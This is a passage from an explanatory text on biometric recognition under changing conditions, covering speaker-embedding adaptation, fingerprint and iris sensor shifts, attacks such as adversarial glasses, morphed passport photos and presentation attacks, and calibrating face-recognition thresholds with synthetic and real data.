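Training on artificially degraded sound can prepare a network for phone calls, but it can also make the network less accurate on videos unless the training set includes undegraded recordings too. Barahona and colleagues reduced YouTube recordings to phone quality and passed half of them through GSM, a mobile phone codec. A network trained on these had an EER of 7.59% on the 2024 evaluation and 2.42% on the videos of VoxCeleb1. Another network of the same type, trained on both the degraded and undegraded recordings, had EERs of 7.53% and 1.65%. Villalba and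 colleagues found no significant benefit from simulated codecs, perhaps because their training data already contained hundreds of thousands of real phone calls.

Barahona and colleagues also lengthened the training samples from 6 seconds to 40 in the final stage of training, which reduced the EER on the 2024 evaluation from 8.51% to 6.47%.

### Twenty speakers are easy to memorise

Before the evaluation, NIST gave each team labelled recordings of 20 people in the new conditions, which Villalba and colleagues used to adapt the PLDA stage of their systems. Their main system without additional data had an EER of 6.30% when they adapted it on ten of the speakers and tested it on the other ten, and 1.49% when they adapted and tested it on all 20. Its EER in the actual evaluation was 5.96%. Only the first test gave a useful forecast, because it tested the system on speakers who weren't in the adaptation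 data.

The same mistake is more harmful in calibration. Calibrating the best single network on speakers already used to train the PLDA stage gave an actual cost of 1.04 on the evaluation, worse than rejecting everyone. Calibrating it on held-out speakers gave 0.395. The minimum cost was about 0.38 in both cases, so the system separated speakers equally well and the difference came almost entirely from the thresholds. Face recognition tests have the same problem when people in the test set are also in the training set.

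### What correction gains

Cumani, Silnova and colleagues (2025), in *Analysis of the ABC classification backends for NIST SRE24*, measured how much they could reduce errors without retraining the network. The table gives the EER, in per cent, on the 2024 evaluation as they added successive corrections to cosine scoring. The first network was trained mainly on phone calls, most of them in English, and the second also on the degraded YouTube recordings.

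| Processing | Phone-call network | YouTube network |
|---|---|---|
| None | 16.24 | 7.57 |
| Keep the directions that best separate speakers | 9.64 | 6.59 |
| Also reduce the effects of language, sex and source | 9.20 | 6.57 |
| Also calibrate each combination of sources separately | 8.75 | 6.54 |

Correction nearly halved the phone-call network's EER, but even with every correction applied, it made more errors than the uncorrected YouTube network. A correction can only rearrange or remove information already in the embedding, so it cannot add a difference between two voices that the network never learned to record.

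These corrections used recordings labelled by speaker. An operator entering a new country may have thousands of phone calls but no record of who is speaking in them.

### Correlation alignment

The simplest correction that needs no labels is to subtract the average embedding of the new recordings, as *Deep Speaker Embeddings for Far-Field Speaker Recognition on Short Utterances* does. Suppose a phone network adds the same displacement, (1, 1), to every embedding. Two strangers whose original embeddings are (1, 0) and (0, 1) have a cosine similarity of 0. The displacement changes their embeddings to (2, 1) and (1, 2), which raises the similarity to 0.8. Subtracting it brings the similarity back to 0. Masks have a similar effect on face recognition when both people wear one.

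The new recordings may also be more spread out in some directions than the old ones. Correlation alignment, or CORAL, corrects for this by changing the old, labelled embeddings so that they have the same spread as the new, unlabelled ones. *The CORAL++ Algorithm for Unsupervised Domain Adaptation of Speaker Recogntion* (2022) sets out the method. It uses covariance matrices, which record how much a set of embeddings varies in each direction and how those variations go together. If C_old and C_new are the two covariance matrices, and x is an old embedding with the average already subtracted, the aligned embedding is

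x′ = C_new^(1/2) · C_old^(−1/2) · x

Multiplying the old embeddings by C_old^(−1/2) gives them a variance of 1 in every direction and removes the correlations between directions. Multiplying by C_new^(1/2) then gives them the variances and correlations of the new recordings. The aligned embeddings keep their speaker labels, so the operator can use them to train a new PLDA model without changing the network.

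The method assumes that a change in total variance affects speakers and recordings in the same proportion. Suppose that, along one direction of the embedding space, the old embeddings have a variance of 4 between speakers and 1 between recordings of the same speaker. If the total rises from 5 to 10 in the new embeddings, CORAL doubles both parts, to 8 and 2. But if the extra variance comes from noisy phone lines, the true values may be 4 and 6. PLDA would then greatly overestimate how similar two recordings of one person should be, and would score many mated pairs too low. The covariance of unlabelled recordings doesn't show which split is correct, because both add up to 10.

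Lee, Wang and Koshinaka (2018), in *The CORAL+ Algorithm for Unsupervised Domain Adaptation of PLDA*, propose a more cautious version that adapts the PLDA model directly. As *A Generalized Framework for Domain Adaptation of PLDA in Speaker Recognition* (2020) formulates it, in a single direction the rule is

new variance = β × old + (1 − β) × max(aligned, old)

The operator chooses β between 0 and 1. With β at 0.5, the variances in the example are 6 and 1.5. A variance can grow but never shrink, which limits the damage if the unlabelled recordings are unusually uniform. But the ratio between the two parts is still 4 to 1, so this version does not solve the problem of the noisy lines.

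Both versions also need enough recordings. If there are fewer recordings than numbers in the embedding, the new covariance matrix has zero variance in some directions, and plain CORAL erases what the old embeddings contained in those directions. The 2,472 unlabelled calls of 2016 exceed that minimum for an embedding of 512 numbers, but a few hundred would not. The calls must also resemble those the system will process. If the operator collects them in quiet offices but the callers are in the street, CORAL aligns the model with the wrong conditions.

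### Score normalisation

Another remedy corrects each score and leaves the embeddings unchanged. The operator collects recordings of other people, called a cohort, and compares both recordings in a trial with all of them. If either recording scores high against many of these strangers, a high score in the trial is weaker evidence of a match.

In the adaptive version, the system keeps only the highest cohort scores for each recording. *Team HYU ASML ROBOVOX SP Cup 2024 System Description* (2024) uses the top 400. If S is the raw score, m and d are the mean and standard deviation of those cohort scores, and the subscripts e and t stand for the enrolment and test recordings, the normalised score is

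S′ = ½ × [ (S − m_e) / d_e + (S − m_t) / d_t ]

Here are two trials with invented figures. All the standard deviations are 0.10.

| Trial | Raw score | Enrolment cohort mean | Test cohort mean | Normalised score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clear call | 0.45 | 0.20 | 0.15 | ½ × (2.5 + 3.0) = 2.75 |
| Noisy call | 0.55 | 0.20 | 0.40 | ½ × (3.5 + 1.5) = 2.50 |

With a threshold of 0.50 on the raw scores, the system accepts the noisy call and rejects the clear one. But the noisy recording resembles almost everybody's voice. After normalisation, the clear call scores higher, and a threshold of 2.6 reverses both decisions.

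This works if the cohort's scores are a good estimate of how strangers would score in the trial. *Cross-Lingual Speaker Verification with Domain-Balanced Hard Prototype Mining and Language-Dependent Score Normalization* (2020) describes a case where they are not. A system enrols people speaking Farsi and uses a cohort of Farsi speakers, but the test recording is in English. Strangers would then score lower than the cohort suggests, so the system subtracts too much and gives the right person too low a score. The paper estimates the difference in scores between Farsi-speaking and English-speaking strangers and corrects the mean by that amount. But the English-speaking strangers in the estimate are Americans, whose English differs from a Farsi speaker's.

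Cumani and colleagues found that adaptive normalisation worsened results in the 2024 evaluation. With cosine scoring and the phone-call network, it raised the EER from 9.20% to 9.92% and the minimum cost from 0.647 to 0.788, even though the researchers had chosen the cohort size that worked best on the evaluation data, an advantage no operator would have. Their cohort came from NIST's 2021 evaluation, which has other languages, and they had too few speakers who matched the new conditions.

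Other evidence is more favourable to score normalisation. Leading teams used it in 2021, and *I4U's Official and Streamlined Audio Systems for NIST SRE24* (Colibro, Vair and colleagues, 2026) describes 2024 systems that include it. In *Using the enrollment gallery as evidence* (2026), an outside cohort increased the share of enrolled speakers correctly identified by about four percentage points on one collection, with false alarms held at 1%. It gave no such benefit on another collection, where the cohort's recordings sounded very different from the test's. Normalisation can also separate speakers better but still leave the threshold wrong. *A Speaker Verification Backend with Robust Performance across Conditions* (2021) reports that normalised scores were badly calibrated in conditions the training data had not covered.

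Cumani and colleagues had more success calibrating each combination of sources separately. They fitted one linear correction to comparisons between two phone calls, another to comparisons between a phone call and a video, and so on. This amounts to using a different threshold for each combination, and it lowered the EER from 9.20% to 8.75%. The method requires labelled mated pairs for every combination, and the system has to identify the type of each recording. That is usually easy for a phone call, but a face recognition system has no record of a stranger's age or region of birth.

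### Fingerprints and irises

Fingerprint systems compare ridge patterns on fingertips, particularly the points where ridges end or fork. Optical sensors photograph the finger through a glass plate, while capacitive sensors measure electrical differences between ridges and valleys. The two produce different images of the same finger, especially if the skin is very dry or wet. Pressing also stretches the skin, so the distances between ridge endings and forks vary with how the person touches the sensor.

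A smaller fingerprint sensor, like a shorter voice recording, gives the system less to compare. Suppose an agency enrols a finger on a large plate that captures 40 ridge points, and later checks it with a small sensor that captures 12. If the threshold requires 15 points in common, the system will reject the right person every time, however good the two images are. A test that used the large plate for both images would not reveal the problem. Lowering the threshold to 10 would let the person through but also produce more false matches.

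Iris cameras usually photograph the coloured ring around the pupil in near-infrared light. The software converts the ring's texture into a string of bits and measures the share of bits that differ between two images. Images of two different eyes differ in about half their bits, while two images of the same eye differ in far fewer. A camera with a different wavelength or focus changes some of the bits, which makes images of the same eye less alike. A pupil that is wider or narrower than at enrolment has the same effect, because it compresses or stretches the texture around it.

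A clear contact lens may only blur part of the iris texture or add a visible edge. A patterned lens covers some of the iris with a printed design, which can cause a false rejection or, if two people wear the same model, a false match. Suppose, for simplicity, that the print determines 60% of the bits in the iris code. If a wearer enrolled without the lens, only about half of those bits will match her stored ones, and the system will probably reject her. If two strangers wear the same model and the print lines up in both images, their codes will differ in only half of the remaining 40%, or 20% of all bits, so a system that accepts any difference below 30% would match them. People can also wear patterned lenses to deceive a system, as they can use replayed voices or fake fingerprints.

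Any biometric system may have to handle people unlike those in its training data, a different sensor from the one used at enrolment, a long gap between samples, or a sample that captures too little of the person. Other shifts are specific to particular traits. Language and speech codecs affect voices, moisture and pressure affect fingerprints, and pupil size affects irises. A mask hides much of a face but leaves the iris visible. Operators can handle a new sensor more easily than most other shifts because they know which device captured each sample. They can store that information with the template, collect samples from the same volunteers on both devices before the change, and calibrate each pair of devices separately.

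## Deliberate shift: disguises, morphs and fake samples

An operator who buys a new sensor can collect samples on it and measure how much accuracy the system loses. This doesn't work for people who want to deceive the system, because they decide what to present after learning something about how it works. Face recognition is traditionally tested on what *Accessorize to a Crime* (Sharif, Bhagavatula and colleagues) calls zero-effort attackers, who don't actively try to fool the software.

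### Averages and worst cases

Under natural shift, the photographs X and X′ of two strangers come from some distribution that does not depend on the software. It may differ from the distribution in the test, but an average error rate exists, and an operator can estimate it by sampling pairs from actual use:

FMR(t) = P( s(X, X′) ≥ t )

An impostor who can choose has a set A of things to present, such as his own face, a mask or somebody's photograph. He gets through if any of them reaches the threshold:

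success(t) = P( max s(a, X′) ≥ t ), with the maximum taken over every a in A

If A contains only one random stranger's face, the two formulas give the same number. Adding options to A can raise the success rate but never lower it. For someone who wants to avoid recognition, the minimum replaces the maximum, and the score has to fall below the threshold.

The formula describes an attacker who always finds the best option in A. Real attackers know less, so a successful attack in an experiment gives a lower limit on what is possible. If every attack tried fails, this shows only that those attacks fail.

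Past frequencies of different attacks are a poor guide to future ones because attackers can adapt to the detector. Suppose a border agency caught 100 people with fakes last year, 95 with printed photographs and five with masks. A detector that stops every photograph and no masks would have stopped 95% of them. Once it is in use, people who would have brought a photograph have a reason to bring a mask instead, and the share it stops may fall towards zero. Natural shifts, such as poorer light in winter, do not change in response to better cameras.

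### The closest of 10,000 strangers

An impostor does not need a disguise if he can choose whom to impersonate. At a false match rate (FMR) of 1 in 100,000, a random stranger almost never passes as the holder of a given passport. But someone with access to 10,000 stolen passports can look for the holder who resembles him most. If the comparisons are independent, the chance that at least one of them reaches the threshold is

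1 − (1 − 0.00001)^10,000 ≈ 9.5%

This is the formula for false positives in a large gallery, except that the impostor now does the searching.

| FMR | One random stranger | Closest of 10,000 | Closest of 1,000,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100,000 | 0.001% | 9.5% | nearly 100% |
| 1 in a million | 0.0001% | 1.0% | 63% |

An impostor looking for someone he falsely matches can improve his chances by searching only among people of his own sex, age and origin. In NIST's 2019 demographic study, strangers who shared all three falsely matched more than ten times as often as random pairs. A tenfold increase in the false match rate would raise his chance of finding one from 9.5% to 63%.

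Real comparisons are not independent. Some people are much easier to match than others, which lowers the average chance below 9.5% but raises it for those who are easy to match. The impostor also has to identify the best candidate, which he can do reliably only with software that ranks faces much as the border agency's does.

*Challenges for Face Recognition* (Busch, 2025) shows that leading algorithms from Idemia and Paravision both falsely match NIST's Mei Ngan with her twin sister. Fewer than about 5 in 10 million pairs of strangers would score as high as the twins did. Identical twins make up about 0.75% of newborns in the United States. A detector of masks and photographs cannot catch a twin or a chosen lookalike, because the face in front of the camera is real.

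Attackers can also impersonate people by learning from the similarity scores a system returns. *Breaking High Confidence* (Kim, Paik and colleagues, 2026) reports that 100 scores per target were enough to impersonate over 92% of the people in one benchmark to Amazon's Rekognition at a threshold of 99, the setting Amazon recommends for law enforcement. A strict threshold limits how often strangers match by accident, but the FMR measured at that threshold doesn't limit how often this kind of attack succeeds.

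### Printed glasses

In 2016 Sharif and colleagues showed that someone could fool a face recognition network by wearing glasses that bystanders might take for ordinary eyewear. They trained one network to recognise ten people and another to recognise 143, with about 97% accuracy on images held back from training. They then used their exact knowledge of how the networks worked to design coloured patterns, printed the patterns on glasses frames and wore the glasses themselves.

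All three wearers avoided recognition at least 80% of the time. Impersonating a particular person was harder. A white man passed as the actress Milla Jovovich in 88% of images, while a Middle Eastern man passed as the actor Clive Owen in only 16%.

In *A General Framework for Adversarial Examples with Objectives*, Sharif, Bhagavatula and colleagues (2018) then tried two defences. One was to add pictures of people in ordinary-looking glasses to the training data, which reduced the share of such wearers that one network misidentified from 27% to about 5%. Glasses designed to defeat the improved network still succeeded in every attempt on digital images, a weakness that a developer testing only for natural shift would have missed.

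The other defence was a separate network trained to detect the attack. In tests on 20 people who were not in its training data, it caught every attack designed without knowledge of the detector and raised no false alarms. The researchers then designed glasses to fool both the detector and the recogniser. Again, every attempt to avoid recognition succeeded, as did at least 90% of attempts at impersonation.

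In tests with real glasses, wearers avoided recognition in 97% of video frames on average, compared with 67% for glasses made by the 2016 method. Impersonation succeeded in 70% of frames, up from 31%. The impersonation rate overstates the danger to any one person, because the researchers picked targets at random and tried up to four, moving to another when an attempt failed.

Knowing the system's internals helped attackers a great deal, though they sometimes succeeded without it. Images designed to avoid recognition by one type of network also worked on a second type in 63% to 88% of cases. Images designed against the second type worked on the first in only 10% to 12%.

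These experiments took place in one room with cooperative wearers at a fixed distance, and each network was trained to recognise at most 143 people. According to *Face De-Identification*, a 2026 survey, flat accessories are less of a practical threat because anti-spoofing checks can detect them and they work less well on commercial systems. The glasses are therefore weak evidence about today's border gates, but much better evidence that the usual tests on held-out data can miss weaknesses, since they defeated two defences that had passed those tests. Later researchers turned to three-dimensional objects.

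### One passport for two people

A morph is a photograph that blends the faces of two or more people. In many countries, applicants supply their own passport photograph, and if the passport office accepts a morph, it issues a genuine passport that two people can use. In their guide for agencies, *Face Analysis Technology Evaluation (FATE) MORPH 4B*, Ngan and Grother (2025) say that nobody knows how common morphs are. Traditional border and immigration checks uncovered the known cases.

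A simplified model shows why the software accepts both people. Suppose the embeddings of two strangers are at right angles, so that their similarity is 0, and the morph's embedding points exactly halfway between them. Its cosine similarity to each stranger's portrait is then

cos 45° = 1/√2 ≈ 0.71

A live picture never matches a portrait perfectly. If a traveller's live picture scores 0.70 against his own portrait, it scores about 0.70 × 0.71, or 0.50, against the morph. The OpenCV program described earlier accepts any score of 0.363 or higher, so both people pass.

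In this model, a better network makes the problem slightly worse. If the network handles differences in lighting and age so well that the live picture scores 0.90 against the true portrait, the score against the morph rises to 0.64. A higher threshold would reject more morphs, but also more honest travellers.

NIST's *FATE MORPH* evaluation records how often a morph matches both of the people whose faces were blended to make it, with each algorithm's threshold set for a false match rate of 1 in 10,000. According to Biometric Update's *NIST sees biometrics developers closing in on operational morph detection*, Ngan showed a workshop in 2026 that five leading developers' algorithms had greatly reduced their miss rates on ordinary photographs over seven years, but that their vulnerability to morphs had fallen little, if at all.

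Agencies can run separate software to detect morphs. A single-image detector examines the submitted photograph for traces of blending, such as odd skin texture or unnatural edges around the iris and nostrils. A differential detector compares the submitted photograph with one known to be genuine, such as one taken at a border gate.

NIST reported in August 2025 that the best single-image detectors caught up to 100% of morphs when trained on examples from the same software, while wrongly flagging 1% of genuine photographs. Detection could fall well below 40% on morphs from unfamiliar software. The best differential detectors caught between 72% and 90% across all the software tested. Ngan and Grother attribute this consistency to the fact that most differential detectors use face recognition to compare the identities in the two pictures, which depends much less on the traces any one program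 leaves.

How single-image and differential detectors compare depends on how attackers choose their morphing software. Suppose a single-image detector catches every morph from program A and 40% of those from program B. If applicants used the two equally often without thinking about detection, it would catch 70%, close to the 72% that was a differential detector's lowest rate in the tests. If they knew which program evaded it better, they would all use B and it would catch 40%. The differential detector would still catch 72% even if they all used the tested program that worked best against it.

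Applicants can also touch up a morph, or print and scan it, which Ngan and Grother show can remove some or all of the visible signs of morphing. Genuine photographs may be printed and scanned too, so a single-image detector has to handle the effects of that process in both genuine photographs and morphs.

Researchers are trying to make single-image detectors less dependent on particular morphing programs. Biometric Update's *Biometric face morph attack detection breakthroughs offer border security hope* describes a detector that Marija Ivanovska's team at the University of Ljubljana trained on artificial traces resembling those of morphing, without producing any morphs. The team found that it did better on unfamiliar, high-quality morphs. This should help as long as new programs leave similar kinds of traces.

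As with watch-list alerts, most flags will be wrong if morphs are rare. If 100 of a million passport applications contained a morph, a detector that catches 72% of morphs and wrongly flags 1% of genuine photographs would find 72 morphs and flag about 10,000 honest applicants. Ngan suggested that agencies first run such software in the background and investigate the flagged cases afterwards, which would also give them a first idea of how common morphs are.

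NIST's preferred remedy is to stop applicants from submitting altered photographs, for example by having officials take the picture. This removes options from A in the earlier formula. It works equally well against unknown morphing programs, as long as the officials and their equipment are trustworthy.

### Fakes in front of the camera

In a presentation attack, someone shows the sensor an artefact or disguise, such as a photograph on a tablet, a silicone mask or a fake fingertip, to pass as another person or avoid recognition. *Face Analysis Technology Evaluation (FATE) Part 10* (Ngan, Grother and Hom, 2023) tested how well 82 algorithms from 45 developers detect such attacks in ordinary pictures. The test included about 20,000 attacks of nine types and 21,000 genuine presentations.

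Developers could submit software to detect impersonation, evasion or both. NIST did not tell them which types of attack it would use, to discourage them from tuning their software to a known list. Afterwards it named only the types that several developers detected well. The table gives the share of attacks that the best algorithm missed when it was allowed to flag 1% of genuine pictures as attacks.

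| Type of attack | Missed, impersonation software | Missed, evasion software |
|---|---|---|
| Printed photograph or screen | 0% | 0.9% |
| The same, with edges and hands out of view | 0.5% | 6% |
| Flexible silicone mask | 0% | 5% |
| Protective face mask | not tested | 0% |
| Undisclosed type 1 | 7% | 13% |
| Undisclosed type 4 | 13% | 62% |
| Undisclosed type 7 | 1.2% | 14% |

These figures overstate how well the technology would work in use, because each cell shows the best algorithm for that type of attack, and an operator has to choose its software before it knows which attacks it will face. The zeros are also uncertain. NIST had 207 pictures of silicone masks, and missing none of them is consistent with a true miss rate of up to about 1.4%, even for masks like those in the test.

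An attacker can usually try more than once. If each attempt with the first undisclosed type had an independent 7% chance of success, the chance of at least one success in ten attempts would be 52%. Repeated attempts with the same object are probably not independent, which would lower this figure, but the attacker can also change the lighting or angle between attempts.

NIST tested the same kind of attack with and without the tablet's frame and the attacker's hands in view. When it zoomed in to hide them, errors rose for every algorithm, in some cases steeply. This shows that some detectors had learned to rely on these cues. In training, a detector learns to use anything that separates the fakes in its training data from the genuine pictures. The edge of a tablet separates them very well, but it goes out of view when someone holds the tablet closer to the camera.

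A detector is thus a learned system with its own training distribution, and it faces two shifts. Genuine pictures may change when the operator installs a new camera or serves a different population. The operator can measure the effect of this natural shift by tracking how often the detector flags honest users. Ngan and colleagues found that this rate varied between demographic groups, but not in a consistent pattern across algorithms. Fakes change when attackers change their methods, and the operator has no representative sample of future attacks.

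This makes it more dependable to set a threshold by the share of honest users flagged than by the share of attacks missed, though both methods are common. An operator can check on its own traffic that it flags at most 1% of honest users, but a limit of 1% missed attacks holds only for attacks like those in the test.

When NIST added up the scores of four of the more accurate algorithms, the combined score outperformed the best single algorithm on every type of impersonation attack, probably because the four relied on partly different clues and a fake that lacked one still showed another.

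ASVspoof, a contest for detectors of synthetic and replayed voices, and LivDet, a contest for detectors of fake fingerprints, have both deliberately included fakes in the test that were made by methods or from materials missing from the training data. Entrants have often done worse on these fakes. Like a morph detector, a voice detector may learn the slight distortions produced by the few programs whose output it was trained on, and a newer speech synthesiser may distort the sound differently or hardly at all. A phone codec can also remove the distortions from a fake voice, or add similar ones to a real one.

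Synthetic voices and faces are designed to resemble the target closely enough that the recogniser gives them a high similarity score. An FMR measured on human strangers therefore doesn't show how often these fakes match, and the system has to rely entirely on the detector to reject them.

Instead of showing a synthetic face to a camera, an attacker may feed a digital image or video directly into the software through a virtual camera, which is called an injection attack. Ngan and colleagues describe this as a particular concern on personal devices, where the software cannot easily tell a virtual camera from a physical one, but they left it out of their NIST test. Injection enlarges A from the objects a camera can photograph to every image a computer can produce. There is no tablet edge or screen glare to detect, so defences have to establish that the picture came from a physical camera. Asking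 the user to blink or turn their head, which the test also left out, helps only if the attacker cannot generate the right response in time.

### Does one kind of robustness bring the other?

In principle, a system that withstands the worst-case inputs in some set also withstands natural shift within that set. But these sets are often narrow, so a network that tolerates any tiny change to the pixels of a photograph may still fail when the person turns their head, which changes nearly all the pixels by a large amount.

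Coping with ordinary variation does not guarantee resistance to attack, because a system with a low average error can still fail on rare inputs, and attackers look for those inputs. For example, training on ordinary glasses did nothing to stop patterns designed to fool the software. Tolerance of age and lighting may even help an attacker who uses a morph, since the software has to accept a traveller who looks somewhat different from the portrait.

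*A comprehensive survey of deep face verification systems* (Kilany and Mahfouz, 2026) concludes that the most popular defence, adding attack images to the training data, protects against specific attacks but leaves systems vulnerable to others.

Methods developed for ordinary images can also help against deliberate attacks. Training on ordinary glasses did stop most people who simply put on a pair to fool the system, and many real attackers may be no more sophisticated than that. When developers improved recognition of masked faces during the pandemic, they also made it harder to avoid a watch list by wearing such a mask, because the pictures are the same. Differential morph detectors perform consistently because they use face recognition technology that developers built for ordinary photographs.

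Whether robustness to natural changes also protects against attacks seems to depend on whether the attacker can make changes that don't occur naturally. Tests with scarves and poor lighting are informative if he can only wear a scarf or pick a dark corner, though he will choose the worst combination of the two. They are nearly irrelevant if he can calculate a pattern that no one would wear by accident. According to Biometric Update, NIST hopes that the morphing problem may disappear if developers learn to tell twins apart, though no results support this yet. A network that could do so would need to rely on details that differ even between almost identical faces, and a blend of two people should get many of those details wrong.

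### The same picture with a different purpose

The international standard on presentation attacks counts something as an attack only if the person presents it "in a fashion intended to interfere with system policy". A camera doesn't record intention, so the same image can have an innocent or a deceptive explanation. Somebody in a surgical mask may have a cold or be hiding from the police, and somebody in heavy make-up may be dressed for a party or trying to avoid recognition by a surveillance camera.

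In its test of evasion detectors, NIST counted 1,209 pictures of people in ordinary protective masks as attacks. The best algorithms found all of them, which shows that they can detect masks, but not how well they could pick out people trying to hide their identity.

The same detection can mean very different things at different times. Suppose that one person in 1,000 at a station wants to avoid recognition. In a normal year, half of these people wear a mask and 1% of everyone else does. The chance that a masked person is hiding is then

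(0.001 × 0.5) / (0.001 × 0.5 + 0.999 × 0.01) ≈ 4.8%

During a pandemic, when all attackers and 95% of everyone else wear masks, the share of flagged people who are attackers falls to about 0.1%. The pictures and the detector are unchanged, but this is concept shift because the relation between the image and the label "attack" has changed. An operator that stops everyone the detector flags would be wrong about 19 times in 20 in the normal year and 999 times in 1,000 during the pandemic.

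Successful attacks are also hard to detect because intent is uncertain. Sharif and colleagues point out that someone who evades recognition inconspicuously can plausibly blame error or chance. They count people who object to shops tracking them as attackers, though many would not. A watch-list camera usually leaves no record of the people it misses, so its operator cannot count how many failures are natural and how many are deliberate. The operator may blame poor image quality when a growing number of people know how to avoid the system.

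At a gate or in a banking app, the operator often doesn't need to work out why someone is wearing a mask, because it can require everyone to uncover their face and take another picture. This delays honest users by a few seconds and prevents attackers from using a mask as a disguise. Police scanning a street usually can't do this, because the people passing by have not asked the system for anything and may have the right to cover their faces.

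## Setting a threshold for travellers who cannot be sampled in advance

An automated border gate compares a live picture of a traveller with the photograph in the traveller's passport and opens if the similarity score reaches a threshold. The operator has to choose that threshold before any traveller has used the gate. The vendor can supply accuracy figures, but these were measured on other people with other cameras. Developers very often have no access to their customers' images either, as Grother, Ngan and Hanaoka (2021) note in *Face Recognition Vendor Test (FRVT) Part 2*.

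### What a kiosk does to a good algorithm

The Federation of American Scientists reports that a leading algorithm's miss rate rose from one in 500 on mugshots to about one in 30 on kiosk photographs, and it calls an increase of this size fairly typical. At a gate with 10,000 travellers a day, officers would have to check about 333 honest people instead of 20. The two rates may not be strictly comparable, because the first comes from comparing pairs and the Federation describes the second as a search of a gallery.

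*FRVT 1:N Identification*, a summary by the vendor Neurotechnology of NIST results from March 2023, allows a cleaner comparison. In each row of the table, the software searched a gallery of 1.6 million images. The first two columns show the share of people it missed when the threshold was set for a false positive identification rate (FPIR) of 0.3%. The last column shows how often Neurotechnology's algorithm failed to rank the right person first, with no threshold.

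| Search | Best algorithm | Neurotechnology | Neurotechnology, no threshold |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mugshot against mugshots | 0.10% | 0.26% | 0.10% |
| Border desk picture against visa photographs | 0.16% | 0.72% | 0.14% |
| Kiosk picture against visa photographs | 4.77% | 24.12% | 5.10% |

Pictures from border desks cause few extra misses, so the gap comes from the kiosk rather than from travel itself or the visa portraits. The kiosk's camera sits above a touchscreen and takes the picture without checking the person's pose. Most people are looking down, some by more than 45 degrees. The picture may cut off a tall person's face above the eyes and show only the top of a short person's. Grother and colleagues say that nobody originally intended these pictures for automated recognition. A gate that guides people to look at a camera should do much better, so the kiosk figure shows how much capture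 conditions matter but doesn't predict how gates will perform.

The last two columns also show the effect of the threshold. In at least 19% of the kiosk searches, Neurotechnology's algorithm ranked the right person first but gave a score below the threshold. A lower threshold would identify many of these people. To find out how many strangers it would also let through, the operator needs non-mated comparisons of similar pictures.

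### Calibrating on faces that do not exist

An operator without pictures of travellers could calibrate its threshold on synthetic ones. Apila (2026) tested this idea in *On the Use of Synthetic Data for Threshold Calibration in Face Recognition*, with the European Union's Entry/Exit System in mind. The system registers the faces and fingerprints of visitors from outside the Union. EU rules require its central matching service to have a false non-match rate (FNMR) below 1% at a false match rate (FMR) of 0.05%, but they do not specify how member states should calibrate the thresholds of their own equipment.

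Apila took thresholds from two collections of synthetic faces. FLUXSyn-ID has 14,889 invented people, each with a document-style portrait and "live" pictures. Syn-Multi-PIE has 10,000, with controlled changes of lighting and pose. For each collection and target FMR, he set the threshold at the score that the target share of 100 million non-mated pairs reached. He then applied those thresholds, using a small network called EdgeFace, to real photographs from Color FERET, which has posed frontal portraits of 994 people, and CFPW, which has frontal pictures of 500 people with varied expressions and lighting. The table gives the FNMR on the real photographs, in per cent.

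| Target FMR | Syn-Multi-PIE threshold, FERET | Syn-Multi-PIE threshold, CFPW | Threshold from both collections, FERET | Threshold from both collections, CFPW |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 0.3 | 28.5 | 0.0 | 14.2 |
| 0.01% | 2.0 | 48.8 | 0.5 | 32.8 |
| 0.001% | 5.9 | 67.6 | 2.6 | 53.0 |

FLUXSyn-ID alone gave the best thresholds, which rejected at most 0.2% of mated pairs on FERET. On CFPW, which was harder, its threshold of 0.570 for a 0.01% target would reject about 14% of mated pairs. This estimate is based on the combined collections' threshold for a 0.1% target, which was almost the same at 0.567.

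All these thresholds were too strict for real faces. With FLUXSyn-ID and a target FMR of 0.1%, the FMR on FERET was 0.0007%, about 140 times lower than intended. This is probably because the network gives two different synthetic people higher similarity scores than two different real people. The average score was 0.015 for real pairs, 0.107 for pairs in FLUXSyn-ID and 0.199 for pairs in Syn-Multi-PIE. A threshold high enough to separate synthetic people therefore rejects many honest travellers.

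A threshold set on synthetic faces can also be too lenient. When Apila applied FLUXSyn-ID's thresholds to Syn-Multi-PIE, the threshold for a target FMR of 0.1% gave 2.39%, about 24 times the target, and the threshold for 0.001% gave an FMR 132 times the target. An operator with only synthetic faces would not know whether its threshold was too strict or too lenient, or by how much. Essex Police was in a similar position when it borrowed a threshold from another company's software.

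Apila also tested 2,175 morphs. At a target FMR of 0.1%, the FLUXSyn-ID threshold accepted 73% of them as the less similar of the two people, the combined threshold 42% and the Syn-Multi-PIE threshold 14%. At 0.01%, the shares fell to 41%, 9% and 2%. (At 0.001%, the paper gives 2.5% for FLUXSyn-ID's threshold of 0.630. This must be an error somewhere, since the higher Syn-Multi-PIE threshold of 0.640 accepted 14%.)

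Apila's results show that two operators with the same software and the same target FMR could differ fivefold in how many morphs they accept. The results do not quite support his conclusion that mismatched synthetic data make a system more vulnerable to morphs. All the thresholds were stricter than they needed to be on real faces, so a threshold that gave an FMR of 0.1% on real faces would be lower and would accept at least as many morphs.

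Apila advises using synthetic faces for development and a first calibration, then validating the threshold on real images from the intended setting, leaving a safety margin and testing with morphs. The study used one small network, and neither of its collections of real images pairs a passport photograph with a picture from a gate. Apila expects conditions in the Entry/Exit System to lie between FERET and CFPW. Across that range, the combined threshold for a target of 0.1% rejects from none to 14% of honest travellers.

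### Three million comparisons without an error

With real images, the operator still needs enough of them. NIST's verification test uses an FMR of 1 in a million by default, Biometric Update reports. If the true FMR is p and the comparisons are independent, the chance of seeing no false match in n comparisons is (1 − p)^n. To conclude with 95% confidence that p is below 1 in a million, the operator needs this chance to be at most 5% when p equals that limit:

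(1 − 0.000001)^n ≤ 0.05, so n ≥ ln 20 / 0.000001 ≈ 3 million

A single false match raises the requirement to about 4.7 million comparisons, and two raise it to 6.3 million.

A system can meet the required FMR and still fail this test. If its true FMR is 1 in 2 million, half the permitted rate, it has only a 22% chance of producing no false matches in 3 million comparisons. To pass three times out of four, it needs an FMR of about a tenth of the permitted rate. Measuring the FMR to within about 10%, instead of just showing that it is low, takes around 100 false matches, which means around 100 million comparisons for a system at the permitted rate.

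Three million comparisons require only about 2,500 volunteers, who form 2,500 × 2,499 / 2, or about 3.1 million, pairs. But each volunteer appears in 2,499 of those pairs, so a face that the network places close to many others will produce a cluster of false matches. In the National Physical Laboratory's replay of street recordings, three volunteers accounted for all seven false alerts.

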